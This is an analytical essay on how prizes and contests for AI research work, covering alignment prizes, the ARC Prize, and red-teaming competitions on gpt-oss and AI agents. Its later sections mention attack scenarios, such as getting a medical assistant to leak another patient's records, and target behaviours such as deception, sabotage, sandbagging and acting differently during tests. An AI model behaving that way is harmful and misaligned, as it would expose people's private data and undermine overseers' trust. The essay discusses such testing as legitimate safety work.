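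Wen, Qiu and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents could outperform people on a well-specified alignment problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 would mean the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 according to Anthropic.

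This is a problem for contests that try to bring people into the field by offering money for higher scores on existing tests. If hourly pay were a fair guide to the cost of effort, a person competing alone against an agent would have costs 37 times higher. In the Tullock model, each side would then spend about $2,500 competing for a $100,000 prize, a tenth of what each would spend if their costs were equal, and the person would have less than a 3% chance of winning. These figures are only a rough illustration, because an hour of an agent's work is not the same as an hour of a person's. Sensible entrants would run agents themselves, which would make the contest more equal again. But much of the extra effort would then be computing time, and an entrant who supervises agents may learn less about alignment than one who does the research.

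People might still be worth attracting if they brought ideas that agents would miss, but starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. The agents did tend to follow the existing literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. When the researchers made agents reject unoriginal methods, the winning methods scored 64 and 66 out of 100 for novelty on two behaviours, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Another AI model gave these scores, so they may not match what an expert would find original. In a separate safety audit, the more novel method did much better than the usual one for one behaviour and worse for the other.

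AI companies have even less reason to wait for a contest to supply such fixes. Chen and colleagues used a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The score doesn't measure overall safety, because it covered only the ten behaviours and the same tests guided the search. But a company that can make small improvements on these tests itself gains little from a prize for them.

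A sponsor could instead ask for results that agents cannot yet find by optimizing a score. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. A sponsor could pay for a realistic test of a newly discovered failure, or for proof that a winning method fails in situations its designers overlooked. This would reward entrants for some of the work they neglect when competing on an ordinary safety score. Such entries are harder to judge, so the sponsor would have to spend more of its budget on people who can tell a serious new danger from an artificial one.

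## What alignment research prizes did for entrants, losers and bystanders

No program can score a new idea about alignment, so most prizes for alignment research have relied on a few researchers to read every entry and choose the winners. An early example, the AI Alignment Prize, ran for four rounds between November 2017 and December 2018. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised it, and Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, paid for it. Its announcements are unusually informative because winners, losers and people who never entered described in the comments what the prize had led them to do.

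### Fewer entries in each round

The first round drew over 40 entries in two months. That was more than the organisers had hoped for, and they tripled the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000, according to Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*. Interest then declined.

| Round | Open for | Entries | Awards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
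| 1 (from November 2017) | 2 months | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 (from January 2018) | 2.5 months | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 (from April 2018) | 2.5 months | 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 (from July 2018) | 5.5 months | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

These payments add up to $60,000. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a summary on LessWrong, which hosted the announcements, gives a total of $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds also add up to $60,000.

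The number of people entering may have fallen less steeply than the table suggests, because Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted participants in the third round, whereas the organisers had counted entries in the first two, and some people submitted several. But fewer people took part in the fourth round than in the third, even though the organisers kept it open for more than twice as long because they thought ten weeks might have been too short. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) then closed the prize in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*.

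In a simple model of contests, such a decline in entries should correct itself, because each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning. The average payment per entry rose from under $400 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth. One commenter used this argument against closing the prize. The organiser who had proposed closing it replied that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was the stronger incentive and that a prize with fewer entries has less of it, so each fall in numbers would lead to another. The entry figures fit this explanation, but they fit his other suggestion, that the novelty had worn off, about as well.

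### Essays the prize may have produced

Scott Garrabrant won the first round with an essay classifying the ways that optimizing for a measure can make it a worse measure. About a fifth of the essay had been in his drafts for months, and he said he probably would not have finished it without the prize. He also credited the prize with getting him to write in public, which led to his later posts.

Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round, gave a similar account. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems, but the prize seemed a suitable place for an essay explaining the reasons behind her research. She thought that without the prize she would probably have written the essay much later or not at all.

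Both of them already worked on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the prize changed what they published and when, rather than what they worked on. That could still matter a good deal to other researchers, who cannot build on unpublished ideas. By March 2018 another researcher had worked with Garrabrant to turn parts of his essay into a formal paper and was planning a sequel.

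Entry figures can miss both work that a prize prompted and people it failed to motivate. They leave out one reader who, encouraged by the organisers to enter the second round, read some of the philosophical literature on how words refer to things, found it no help and submitted nothing from it. They also leave out another who considered writing more to compete for the money but did no extra work.

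The announcement of the first winners also reached people who had ignored the contest. One reader said it had spurred them to put real effort into alignment, and was confident the money was not why. They had once argued with one of the winners as an equal, and now concluded that serious researchers wanted contributions from amateurs. Advocates of prizes hope for this kind of effect on non-entrants, but the reader was describing a new intention, and many people do not act on theirs.

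### Paying for work already under way

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won first prize in the second round for a 67-page paper on the ways an AI system's goals can go wrong. One commenter asked what the sponsor gained by rewarding a paper that was already in progress, if the aim was to stimulate work that would not otherwise exist. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next*, had set no rule against rewarding such papers.

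The funder replied that he wanted people who do good alignment work to reliably have money. Refusing to pay for work already under way, he said, would leave the money with him instead of a researcher. It would also be hard to enforce, since every winner would have to make it look plausible that the prize had caused the work, and he already wished there were less social pressure to do so. That pressure is a reason to discount what Garrabrant and Kosoy said about their own essays, although an old draft that was one-fifth finished is a more convincing detail than a general expression of thanks.

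Most of the money went to people who were already established in alignment research. Three unaffiliated writers won $5,000 of the $30,000 paid in the first two rounds. Across all four rounds, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Alexander Turner won or shared in prizes worth $38,000, nearly two-thirds of the total. One commenter looked at 16 of the awards and could not find a winner with a full-time job or project outside alignment.

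Turner objected that he had been designing molecules by computer and finishing coursework when he wrote his first winning entry. He worked on it for five to ten hours a week, initially for his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and later as a statistics project. So the clearest exception to the commenter's rule also had reasons other than the prize to do the work. He spent about 13 hours on his other third-round entry, which he began because another researcher had pointed out a serious flaw in the first. When he won again in the fourth round, CHAI (2019) announced him as a former intern.

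### Why some people stopped entering

A commenter on the fourth-round announcement guessed that about 30 people had tried alignment research in the early rounds and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce. The commenter had felt this way in the second round and would probably have stopped too if the prize had been their only motive. This is the discouragement effect, and it affected people a field-building prize most needs to keep. But the figure of 30 is only the difference between the first and last entry counts, so it can't be used to determine who left or why.

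Another commenter had stopped thinking about the prize after concluding that it would go to prestigious people for work they would have done anyway. Two more had the same impression, though one of them had never felt part of the intended audience. Another non-entrant had a full-time job and thought a winning entry would take about a month. These accounts come from a handful of people who were still reading the forum after the prize ended, so they probably exclude people who had left the field entirely.

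One reply was that the critics expected results too soon. On this view, paying leading researchers for work they would have done anyway wastes money at first, but promising newcomers eventually notice that good work reliably earns a reward and start to build the skills they need. This could easily take more than a year, so a sponsor should commit in advance to continuing for some time.

The four rounds did not test this idea, because the organisers never promised more than the next round. Two disappointed readers lend it some support. One had missed the last deadline and was preparing an entry for the next round, which was never held. The other had expected the prize to provide useful motivation later in a doctorate. But a sponsor who followed the advice would have to keep paying for several years while the entries showed no sign of success.

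The organisers tried to help people who lost by emailing comments to many first-round entrants and publishing a summary of their typical feedback. But they declined to list all the entries, arguing that much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. This makes winning more prestigious but makes it harder for others to find useful ideas in losing entries.

After reading the discussion, one contributor concluded that beginners need gradual rewards instead of a single high-stakes competition and suggested paying people to study and to mentor others. Several commenters thought the real shortage was of mentors, and doubted that prizes would help because people who could mentor already did. One organiser promised to write up the lessons within a month. Readers reminded him, and one who later looked for the write-up could not find it.

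### A contest that paid everyone above a threshold

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to report the information it has. Entrants did not have to beat one another. Suppose someone tampers with a camera and a model predicts what the camera will show. The model may have information that the picture is fake, but training could still teach it to describe what a person looking at the screen would believe. ARC wanted a training method that would make the model report accurately.

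The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a counterexample to every method it had considered, meaning a situation in which the method would fail. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the known counterexamples, even if ARC could then think of a new one. An especially promising idea that was new to ARC could earn $50,000. Entrants therefore did not automatically lose a prize to a stronger rival, as they might have in the AI Alignment Prize. Entering early still helped, because once ARC published a counterexample to a popular idea, later entries had to overcome it.

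The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in prizes for proposals among the 30 received by mid-January. By the end of the contest a month later, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. About 28% of the proposals won a prize or an honourable mention, and none won the top prize.

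ARC's contest drew a much larger response than any round of the AI Alignment Prize, but ARC also spent more than four times what that prize paid across all four rounds. ARC offered a clearly defined problem, and the field had grown since the earlier prize, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from the rules.

ARC said a major purpose of its contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It invited "dumb questions", offered to comment on rough outlines and paid for good ideas even when it had already thought of them. This is closer to the gradual rewards recommended in the earlier discussion. A rejected entrant would at least have studied a long technical report and tried to answer its objections, which is useful practice for research.

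There is some evidence that ideas passed between participants. ARC also gave four people retroactive prizes for suggestions they had made before the contest. One of them estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without reading a comment by Scott Viteri, and asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of his prize. Viteri then won $10,000 for a proposal of his own. Another recipient, John Maxwell, had been one of the unaffiliated winners in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize. He was evidently still contributing ideas four years later, but one winner's example is weak evidence about the people who lost.

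It is less clear that the proposals influenced later research. The contest had asked for training methods, but ARC's next major paper on the subject was about how to formalise the presumption of independence, a mathematical question that had become central to its approach. ARC may have learned from the entries which routes to abandon, which would be a real benefit, but its change of direction is weak evidence that it did.

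A better test of what winning did would compare entrants whose proposals narrowly cleared ARC's threshold with those who narrowly missed it, and count how many in each group were working on alignment three years later. The two groups should have been about equally able, so a large gap would suggest that the money or recognition mattered. If the rates were the same, winning probably made little difference, but entering might have. Testing that would also require following people who read ARC's report and decided not to enter.

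### How contests look to established researchers

The AI Alignment Awards, launched later in 2022, offered prizes for work on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system learns a different goal from the intended one and pursues it competently in new situations. The organisers were also looking for talent, because they expected people who reasoned well about these problems to be well suited to alignment research. They reported receiving 118 submissions and awarding seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honorary mentions of $1,000. At least one entrant who received an honorary mention published the proposal on a public forum, with a list of ways it might fail, so readers could learn from an entry that had not won a main prize.

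The announcement drew a complaint from a machine learning researcher who liked the idea of the contest. He had skimmed the publication records of the four judges and found only one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference among them. He worried that outsiders would conclude that people working on alignment had plenty of money but could not find a senior researcher who took it seriously. He expected more than 60% of the people in his own laboratory to react in roughly this way if he showed them the contest.

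If he was right, a contest can put off people who don't enter but whose respect the field wants, and larger prizes could make this worse. But the 60% was his guess, and the organisers had a reasonable defence. Their main audience was not established researchers, and they had chosen judges who had thought about these particular problems, including the first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization. They had also consulted several machine learning researchers before the launch, and none had called the contest extremely weird.

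A researcher helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize agreed with the complaint and thought his own contest raised some of the same concerns. The contest asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. He thought its more precise scoring rules, larger and more varied panel, and outside reviewers reduced the problem. Entrants supplied sets of test questions, so other researchers could run a winning task on their own models instead of relying on the judges' opinion. The AI Alignment Awards could not easily do the same, because its organisers believed nobody had yet defined corrigibility or goal misgeneralization well enough to score answers precisely. Sponsors may therefore find it hardest to earn mainstream researchers' respect for contests on the questions that most need new people.

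### What a small change in later research is worth

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to estimate how much a contest benefits its entrants. It modelled its Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at a leading machine learning conference to find trojans (backdoors) in AI models. The model applies the same effect to winners and losers. Since most entrants lose, the result is largely an estimate of the contest's effect beyond the winners.

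The Center estimated that a contest costing $65,000, of which about $50,000 was prize money, would produce 26 quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). The Center counted a professor as ten scientists, an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one, and Trojan research as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

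The result depends heavily on what entrants do afterwards. The Center assumed that scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered already spent half their research time on relevant trojan work and half on topics with almost no relevance to safety. It also assumed that the contest would shift 2% of their later research towards trojans, which would raise the average relevance of their research from 5.05 to 5.15. The 5.15 figure requires the 2% to apply only to the half of their time not already spent on trojans, so one hour in every hundred changes. The Center assumed that engineers, who made up a large share of the entrants, would not change their later work at all.

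At the Center's estimate of roughly $300 per participant, the contest would have had about 200 entrants. If entrants shifted one hour in a hundred to trojan research, that would equal at most two people switching to it, and fewer without the engineers. Nobody could detect such an effect in the growth of the field.

Halving the assumed shift halves the benefit from later research. If the shift is zero, the only benefit left is from what entrants did during the contest. The table shows results with all 26 years coming from later research, and with a quarter of them coming from the contest itself. The split is invented for illustration.

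| Assumed shift in later research | Research years if all come later | Per $1 million | Research years if a quarter come from the contest | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26 | 400 | 26 | 400 |
| 1% | 13 | 200 | 16 | 250 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 100 |

The Center estimated that paying a talented scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year would produce 84 quality-adjusted research years, or about 170 per $1 million. The contest therefore looks more than twice as cost-effective as the salary at a shift of 2%, slightly better at 1% and worse at zero. If all of the contest's benefit comes from later research, it is less cost-effective than the salary at any shift below about 0.85%.

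The Center based its assumptions about research topics on practitioners' stated beliefs, adjusted for consistency. It acknowledged that this method was not robust and recommended comparing participants' research before and after a contest with that of a control group. But a difference of one percentage point would be very hard to measure among 200 people, so even a good study might not settle whether this contest beat the salary.

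The choice of topic makes an even bigger difference. The Center also modelled a hypothetical $50,000 prize for making AI systems averse to seeking power, a subject it considered ten times as relevant as trojans. With the same assumed shift of 2%, the estimated benefit was 490 research years. Someone who accepted the Center's assumptions about how people respond to prizes but doubted its ranking of topics could reach a very different answer. The estimate might also be too low, since it includes no effect on researchers who never entered.

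### Making rewards regular enough to plan around

In 2026 Max Harms set up the Corrigibility Research Fund, which takes something close to the patient approach that people recommended when the AI Alignment Prize closed. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he promised at least $200,000 that year, about half in grants and half in prizes for finished work. He argued that prizes reward results a judge can already see, spare researchers an application and bring attention to good ideas. He also thought they sometimes produce more research per dollar, because many people will think about a problem in the hope of winning.

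This last advantage cannot apply to work that researchers finished before they knew about the fund. The largest award that Harms describes, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a method of turning nearly any goal into one that gives an AI system no reason to resist correction. Hudson (2025) had published the method in *Corrigibility Transformation* the previous October, before the fund existed. *Corrigibility Transformation* also appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026.

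Awards for past work can encourage new work only if other researchers hear about them. Harms gave $27,000 to six researchers in July but delayed announcing it while he considered combining the announcement with the next awards. In the discussion under *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, another funder urged him to publicise awards as he made them. He named the July winners in September, along with the recipients of another $48,000, so any wider effect of the July money probably began only then.

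The sums are also small for anyone planning a career. Over both rounds, $75,000 went to about two dozen people, an average of roughly $3,000 each. One supporter of the AI Alignment Prize had suggested that prizes might start to work once a productive researcher could expect to live on them, and these are far too small for that. Harms intended to award at least $60,000 more in December and to let the same work win again in later years. But he could not guarantee that the fund would survive, so researchers who begin a paper now can't be sure there will be a prize when they finish.

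He would like investors to pay researchers in advance in return for a share of later prizes. This could help people who cannot afford to work unpaid, though investors would also have to believe that future prizes will be offered.

Harms chose corrigibility partly because so few people worked on it directly. In 2026 he called their number "vanishingly tiny", several years after the AI Alignment Awards attracted 118 submissions on corrigibility and goal misgeneralization. The earlier contest does not seem to have created a large community around the problem, although Harms has a reason to emphasise neglect and did find about two dozen researchers to reward. Some commenters objected that solving corrigibility could give enormous power to whoever controls an obedient AI system. Harms has given prize money to one critic of corrigibility and said he might reward a good argument that research on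 it is harmful.

His grants have so far brought in more newcomers than his prizes, as one would expect, since people can get a grant before doing the work. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* describes over 100 applications for about $2.5 million, of which Harms funded eight, for a total of $132,000. Hudson received another $20,000, but several other grantees were new to AI safety, including a robotics founder changing careers and a physician who asked for $1,500. Two of the newcomers had first contacted Harms after hearing him on a podcast.

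Harms hopes that within a year the fund will have led several people to see corrigibility as their subfield. Because the grants and prizes share a sponsor, a subject and a timetable, a rise in the number of corrigibility researchers would not show whether the grants or the prizes had caused it. Harms has recorded how some of his grantees first became interested, and recording this for every new entrant would at least show whether any of them mention the prizes.

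## Whether winning methods are shared and reused

A contest that brings few new people into a field can still help it if entrants produce methods that others can use. Other researchers benefit from a method only once they can read about it, but its inventor is more likely to win by keeping it secret from rivals during the contest.

Suppose a team's new method gives it a 40% chance of winning $100,000. If it publishes the method halfway through the contest and rivals copy it, its chance might fall to 25%, so publishing early costs the team $15,000 on average. Publishing after the judging does not affect who wins, but it may still hurt the team, for example by letting competitors match its product. If keeping the method secret is worth $1 million to the team, it will not publish it for a $100,000 prize.

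Organisers have dealt with this conflict in three ways. Some have entrants share their work during the contest. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) gives the example of the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for better predictions of how people would rate films and made intermediate solutions public. Other organisers require publication at the end, as DARPA did with the finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge. Others don't require publication at all. The winner of the Ansari X Prize, for instance, kept ownership of its spacecraft technology.

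### An experiment on sharing during a contest

Boudreau and Lakhani used a two-week contest on TopCoder, a programming platform, to test the effect of early publication. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program to compare and label a large set of genetic sequences quickly and accurately. Software scored every submission, so entrants could keep improving and resubmitting their programs.

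The economists randomly divided the 733 people who signed up into three groups of similar skill, and people competed only against others in their group. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's program until the contest ended, although everyone could see the scores. In the open group, each program became visible to the whole group as soon as its author submitted it. The mixed group followed closed rules for the first week and open rules for the second.

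Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. In the closed group, all of it went to the five best entries. In the open group, the five best shared half, and the other half went to people whose earlier programs the winners said they had used.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
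| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing reduced effort, as expected from the simple example. About 19% of the closed group submitted something, compared with 14% of the open group. The average entrant submitted seven programs in the closed group and three in the open group. Entrants in the open group also reported working fewer hours (10, compared with 14 in the closed group), though only 60% of entrants answered that question.

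Even so, the open group produced by far the best program. Its entrants opened an average of 34 of each other's solutions, and most moved towards approaches that were scoring well. People in the closed group spent a lot of time on approaches that never scored highly. But sharing did little for the typical entrant, since the median score was slightly lower in the open group than in the closed one.

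In the open group, 46 people who submitted no programs looked at other people's, about seven each. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that they may have been curious or wanted to learn, but that some may have decided against entering after seeing the competition. Early publication could therefore both teach newcomers and discourage them from entering.

The experiment ran only once under each rule, and one unusually good programmer could have greatly raised a group's best score. Sharing may also not be the only reason effort fell, because the top prizes in the open group were half as large. The economists warn against concluding that open contests generally produce better work. Entrants in this contest could copy the leaders because automatic scoring showed who was ahead. In an alignment contest without such a score, everyone might copy an approach that looks convincing but is wrong.

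The mixed group may be the most useful to a sponsor. It had nearly as many entrants and approaches as the closed group, a better top score and the highest median. If that result held up in other contests, organisers could let people work separately until they had tried a wide range of ideas, then make them share.

### The ARC Prize

The best documented AI case is the ARC Prize, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center and rewards capability rather than safety. Entrants build AI systems to solve a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most of the puzzles are easy for people. The organisers hope that solving them will bring AI closer to general intelligence,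 so someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might consider the competition's spillovers harmful.

In an earlier contest on the same puzzles, held in 2020, the winning program solved 20% of the hidden test puzzles. All the entries together solved 49%, according to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation behind the current competition. The losing programs therefore solved many puzzles that the winner's did not, and combining all the entries could have more than doubled the winning score.

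The ARC Prize began in June 2024, offering $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of the hidden puzzles, plus $50,000 for the highest scores and $75,000 for the best papers. Only teams that published their code could win. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) explain in *ARC Prize 2024* that large AI companies no longer publish most of their research, and that the organisers wanted to encourage people to share theirs. By November, 1,430 teams had entered. Nobody reached 85%, but the best score had risen from 33% to 55.5%.

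The competition also seems to have influenced companies beyond its winners. The organisers knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles, and several large corporate laboratories had told them about new internal projects. The organisers do not name these companies or say what each would have done otherwise, so the claim is hard to check. The money was probably not the main attraction, since first place for the highest score paid $25,000 and a startup could collect the $600,000 only by giving its method away. A high score on a well-known test of reasoning, however, could impress investors and customers.

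MindsAI had the highest score in the 2024 ARC Prize contest but chose not to publish its code. That made it ineligible for the $25,000 prize, which went to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5%. ARC Prize conceded that paying people to publish was "not quite compatible" with teams like MindsAI. The public still got code that performed almost as well as MindsAI's.

MindsAI's main idea spread anyway. Since 2023 the team had been using test-time training, in which a model gets a little extra training on each puzzle's examples before answering. Chollet and colleagues report that its success inspired many teams, including the ARChitects, to develop their own versions, and several of these teams published their code. So a contest can spread the knowledge that a method works even when the inventor keeps the details secret, but other teams then have to work out those details themselves.

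### More papers from the same number of teams

In 2025 the organisers switched to a harder set of puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the number of teams hardly changed, at 1,455, but the number of papers rose from 47 to 90. They see the rise as a sign of growing research interest.

Larger prizes do not explain the increase. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the new puzzles, lists the same $75,000 for papers as the year before, so the average prize money per paper fell from about $1,600 to about $830. The organisers later added more awards because the papers were so good. But the papers were entries for a prize, and in the second year people could write up ideas left over from the first. The increase is good evidence that entrants explained more of their work, but weaker evidence that interest grew outside the competition.

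MindsAI took part again, and this time it shared its code and came third. ARC Prize (2025) does not explain the change of mind.

### Following one method from winner to successor

The clearest example of reuse begins with the ARChitects' winning entry from 2024. The team trained an existing language model on many altered versions of the contest's puzzles, then trained it a little more on each new puzzle. The system chose the answer that stayed most stable when the puzzle was presented in different ways. The team had to publish its code to collect the prize, so anyone could start from it the following year.

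Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, competing as NVARC, improved the ARChitects' 2024 method and trained their model on large amounts of artificially generated data. They won in 2025 by solving 24% of the new puzzles. The ARChitects, who had switched to a different design, came second with 17%.

NVARC also used parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small system that improves its answer in repeated steps. Its creator, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the $50,000 first prize for papers in the same competition. Another entrant, R. McGovern, received an honourable mention for a paper on adapting the model to each new puzzle. So rivals were building on one another's published work before the contest ended, although they weren't required to publish that early.

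This is reuse by competitors, a narrower effect than reuse by people who did not enter. Puget had also entered in 2024, when one of his papers was a runner-up. To show that a winning method had spread further, someone would have to trace the code into projects that were not competing for the prize.

The large AI companies have evidently adopted the ARC-AGI puzzles as a measure of reasoning. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported scores on them when they released models in 2025, but they could do this without using anything the contestants had invented. By the end of that year, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had checked solved 37.6% of the newer puzzles, at $2.20 a puzzle. NVARC's system cost only $0.20 a puzzle and ran under tight limits on computing power, so its method might have been worth borrowing, but a higher score from a company doesn't show that the company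 borrowed it.

ARC Prize credits the competition with contributing to a wider shift in opinion towards AI systems that search for solutions. It points to AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, and o1, which OpenAI previewed in September. But the competition opened only in June, so both companies were almost certainly well into this work before they could have learned from the entries.

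### Paying people to publish before the end

The 2026 competition now also includes a set of unfamiliar video games whose rules and goals an AI system has to discover by playing. The organisers added milestone prizes for the best open solutions partway through the competition. The first, worth $37,500, covered solutions that teams had published by June 30, and a second covered those published by September 30.

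A milestone prize compensates teams for the advantage they give up by publishing early. The team in the earlier example would lose $15,000 on average by publishing halfway through, so it should publish if its expected winnings from the milestone prize are higher. A team with a better secret method would need a larger prize to publish, so the strongest competitors may be the ones who wait.

When ARC Prize (2026) announced the June winners, it told newcomers that the quickest way to start was to copy one of the organisers' templates or an existing entry and try to improve it. Two of the three winning teams had already built on a template. Copying makes entering much easier, but it may also reduce variety, as it did in the TopCoder experiment. The two template-based entries were very similar, both showing pictures of the game to the same open model and asking it to choose the next moves. The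 winning entry, from Tufa Labs, instead had a model write and run short programs as it played.

The milestone prizes will have worked if many final entries improve on the published ones. If the leading teams held back their best ideas until after September 30, the organisers will have paid mainly for work those teams did not mind giving away.

### OpenAI's red-teaming challenge

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a language model anyone can download and run. On the same day it opened a three-week red-teaming competition to find new safety problems in the model, including deception, sabotage and behaving differently during tests. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), a copy of the competition's rules, lists ten prizes of $50,000 and judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models.

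Each team could report up to five problems. It had to submit a file of prompts and model responses for each one, and a single article explaining how it had found them. The judges scored each problem on its severity, its novelty, how many people it could harm, how easily others could reproduce it, and what it added to testing methods. Code was optional but could earn extra credit. OpenAI requires entrants in another of its contests, the Parameter Golf Challenge, to put their code in a public repository under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

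The rules required teams to keep their files of findings private until the deadline, and a duplicate of a known problem scored nothing for novelty. But the highest mark for code required other people to widely adopt a team's package during the competition, so teams had some reason to share their tools early while hiding what they had found with them.

OpenAI's red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss drew more than 5,900 sign-ups and over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). In October, some of the prizewinners and runners-up presented their work at an online workshop: fifteen teams, or roughly one in 40 of those that had entered. ndurner, an entrant who received an honourable mention, describes the workshop in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. ndurner's favourite project included code with clear instructions and described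 a weakness that also affected another OpenAI model, o4-mini. This makes the project more useful to other researchers than a trick that works on a single model.

In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI promised to publish a report after the contest, along with a set of tests based on the findings it had confirmed. Such tests are probably the best way to spread the results beyond the entrants, since a developer could run them on a new model without reading 600 articles. They matter more for an open model because OpenAI cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the findings are mainly useful for the next model.

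Reuse by outsiders is harder to trace here than in the ARC Prize. Holistic AI, a company that sells software for managing AI risks, won $50,000 with University College London for a way of testing AI agents (Holistic AI, 2025). The company's press release about the award also advertises its commercial platform. The prize may well help Holistic AI develop and sell the method, but that would be a benefit to one of the winners.

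A paper from October 2025, *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, studies the same model and cites the competition, but the citation does not show that it used a method from the competition. The paper may have started as an entry, because it also cites work on reward hacking, sabotage and models that hide their abilities, all of which were on OpenAI's list of suggested topics. If so, an entrant published its work more widely, which still has some value for people who did not take part.

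### What a safety sponsor can expect to be different

A sponsor of safety research should find it easier than the ARC Prize did to persuade teams to publish. MindsAI could hope to earn more by keeping its method secret than by winning the prize. A better way to make AI systems accept correction has few potential buyers, so whoever finds one would usually lose little by publishing it. Companies that sell security testing have more to lose by publishing their methods. Some attacks could also help criminals if they became public, so AI companies often share attack data only with selected researchers.

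NVARC could build on the ARChitects' work because the contest came back every year, the code was published, and a hidden test showed whether a change was an improvement. The same kind of reuse could happen with some safety problems. For example, a yearly contest in detecting backdoors could meet all three conditions. The AI Alignment Prize was unable to do so because its entries were mostly essays and its organisers never promised more than one further round.

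The response from startups is much less likely to carry over to safety contests. They presumably moved to working on ARC-AGI because they expected better reasoning to be valuable whether or not they won, and the big AI companies were happy to advertise high scores. A company gains less from announcing that its model rarely deceives the people who test it, and it may not want to publish a bad result. Prompt injection is closer to the ARC case, since companies have a commercial reason to stop it. For most other safety problems, a sponsor would have to pay to attract some of the interest that the ARC Prize got for free.

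Part of that money could reward reuse. A duty to publish achieves little if nobody maintains the code, as happened with most of the systems from the AI Cyber Challenge. A sponsor with $100,000 might award $70,000 at the judging and keep $30,000 for entrants whose methods other groups were using a year later, whether or not those entrants won. Boudreau and Lakhani did something similar when they gave half the open group's prize money to the people whose work the winners built on. They relied on the winners to identify those people, and a sponsor with more money at stake would need to check that the reported users were real and independent of the entrant.

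## Red-teaming competitions and what AI companies did with the results

Attacks on AI models are most useful to the models' developers, who can retrain a model or install a filter before customers run into the problem. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions and passes on attacks from them to the companies that take part. One of these companies, Anthropic, regularly publishes how well its newer Claude models resist such attacks. Outsiders can therefore trace how the contest results affect a company's practice, which they can rarely do with alignment prizes.

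### The 2025 agent challenge

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, offered the public prizes for attacking AI agents, which are models that use tools such as an email account or a payment system to carry out tasks. In one scenario, an entrant had to get an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. The institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies also contributed to the $171,800 in prize money.

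*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 scenarios. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and entrants broke every model in every scenario. According to Gray Swan (2025), success rates ranged from 1.47% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Several of the models were unreleased, so their developers had a chance to fix weaknesses before launch. Seven models stayed anonymous at their developers' request, so the public learned less than the developers did.

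Only 161 people, about 8% of participants, won money. But a successful attack was useful no matter who found it, and the sponsors paid less than $3 in prize money for each one. Gray Swan gave the sponsoring companies the full set of attacks so they could build their own tests and check the safeguards on their next models.

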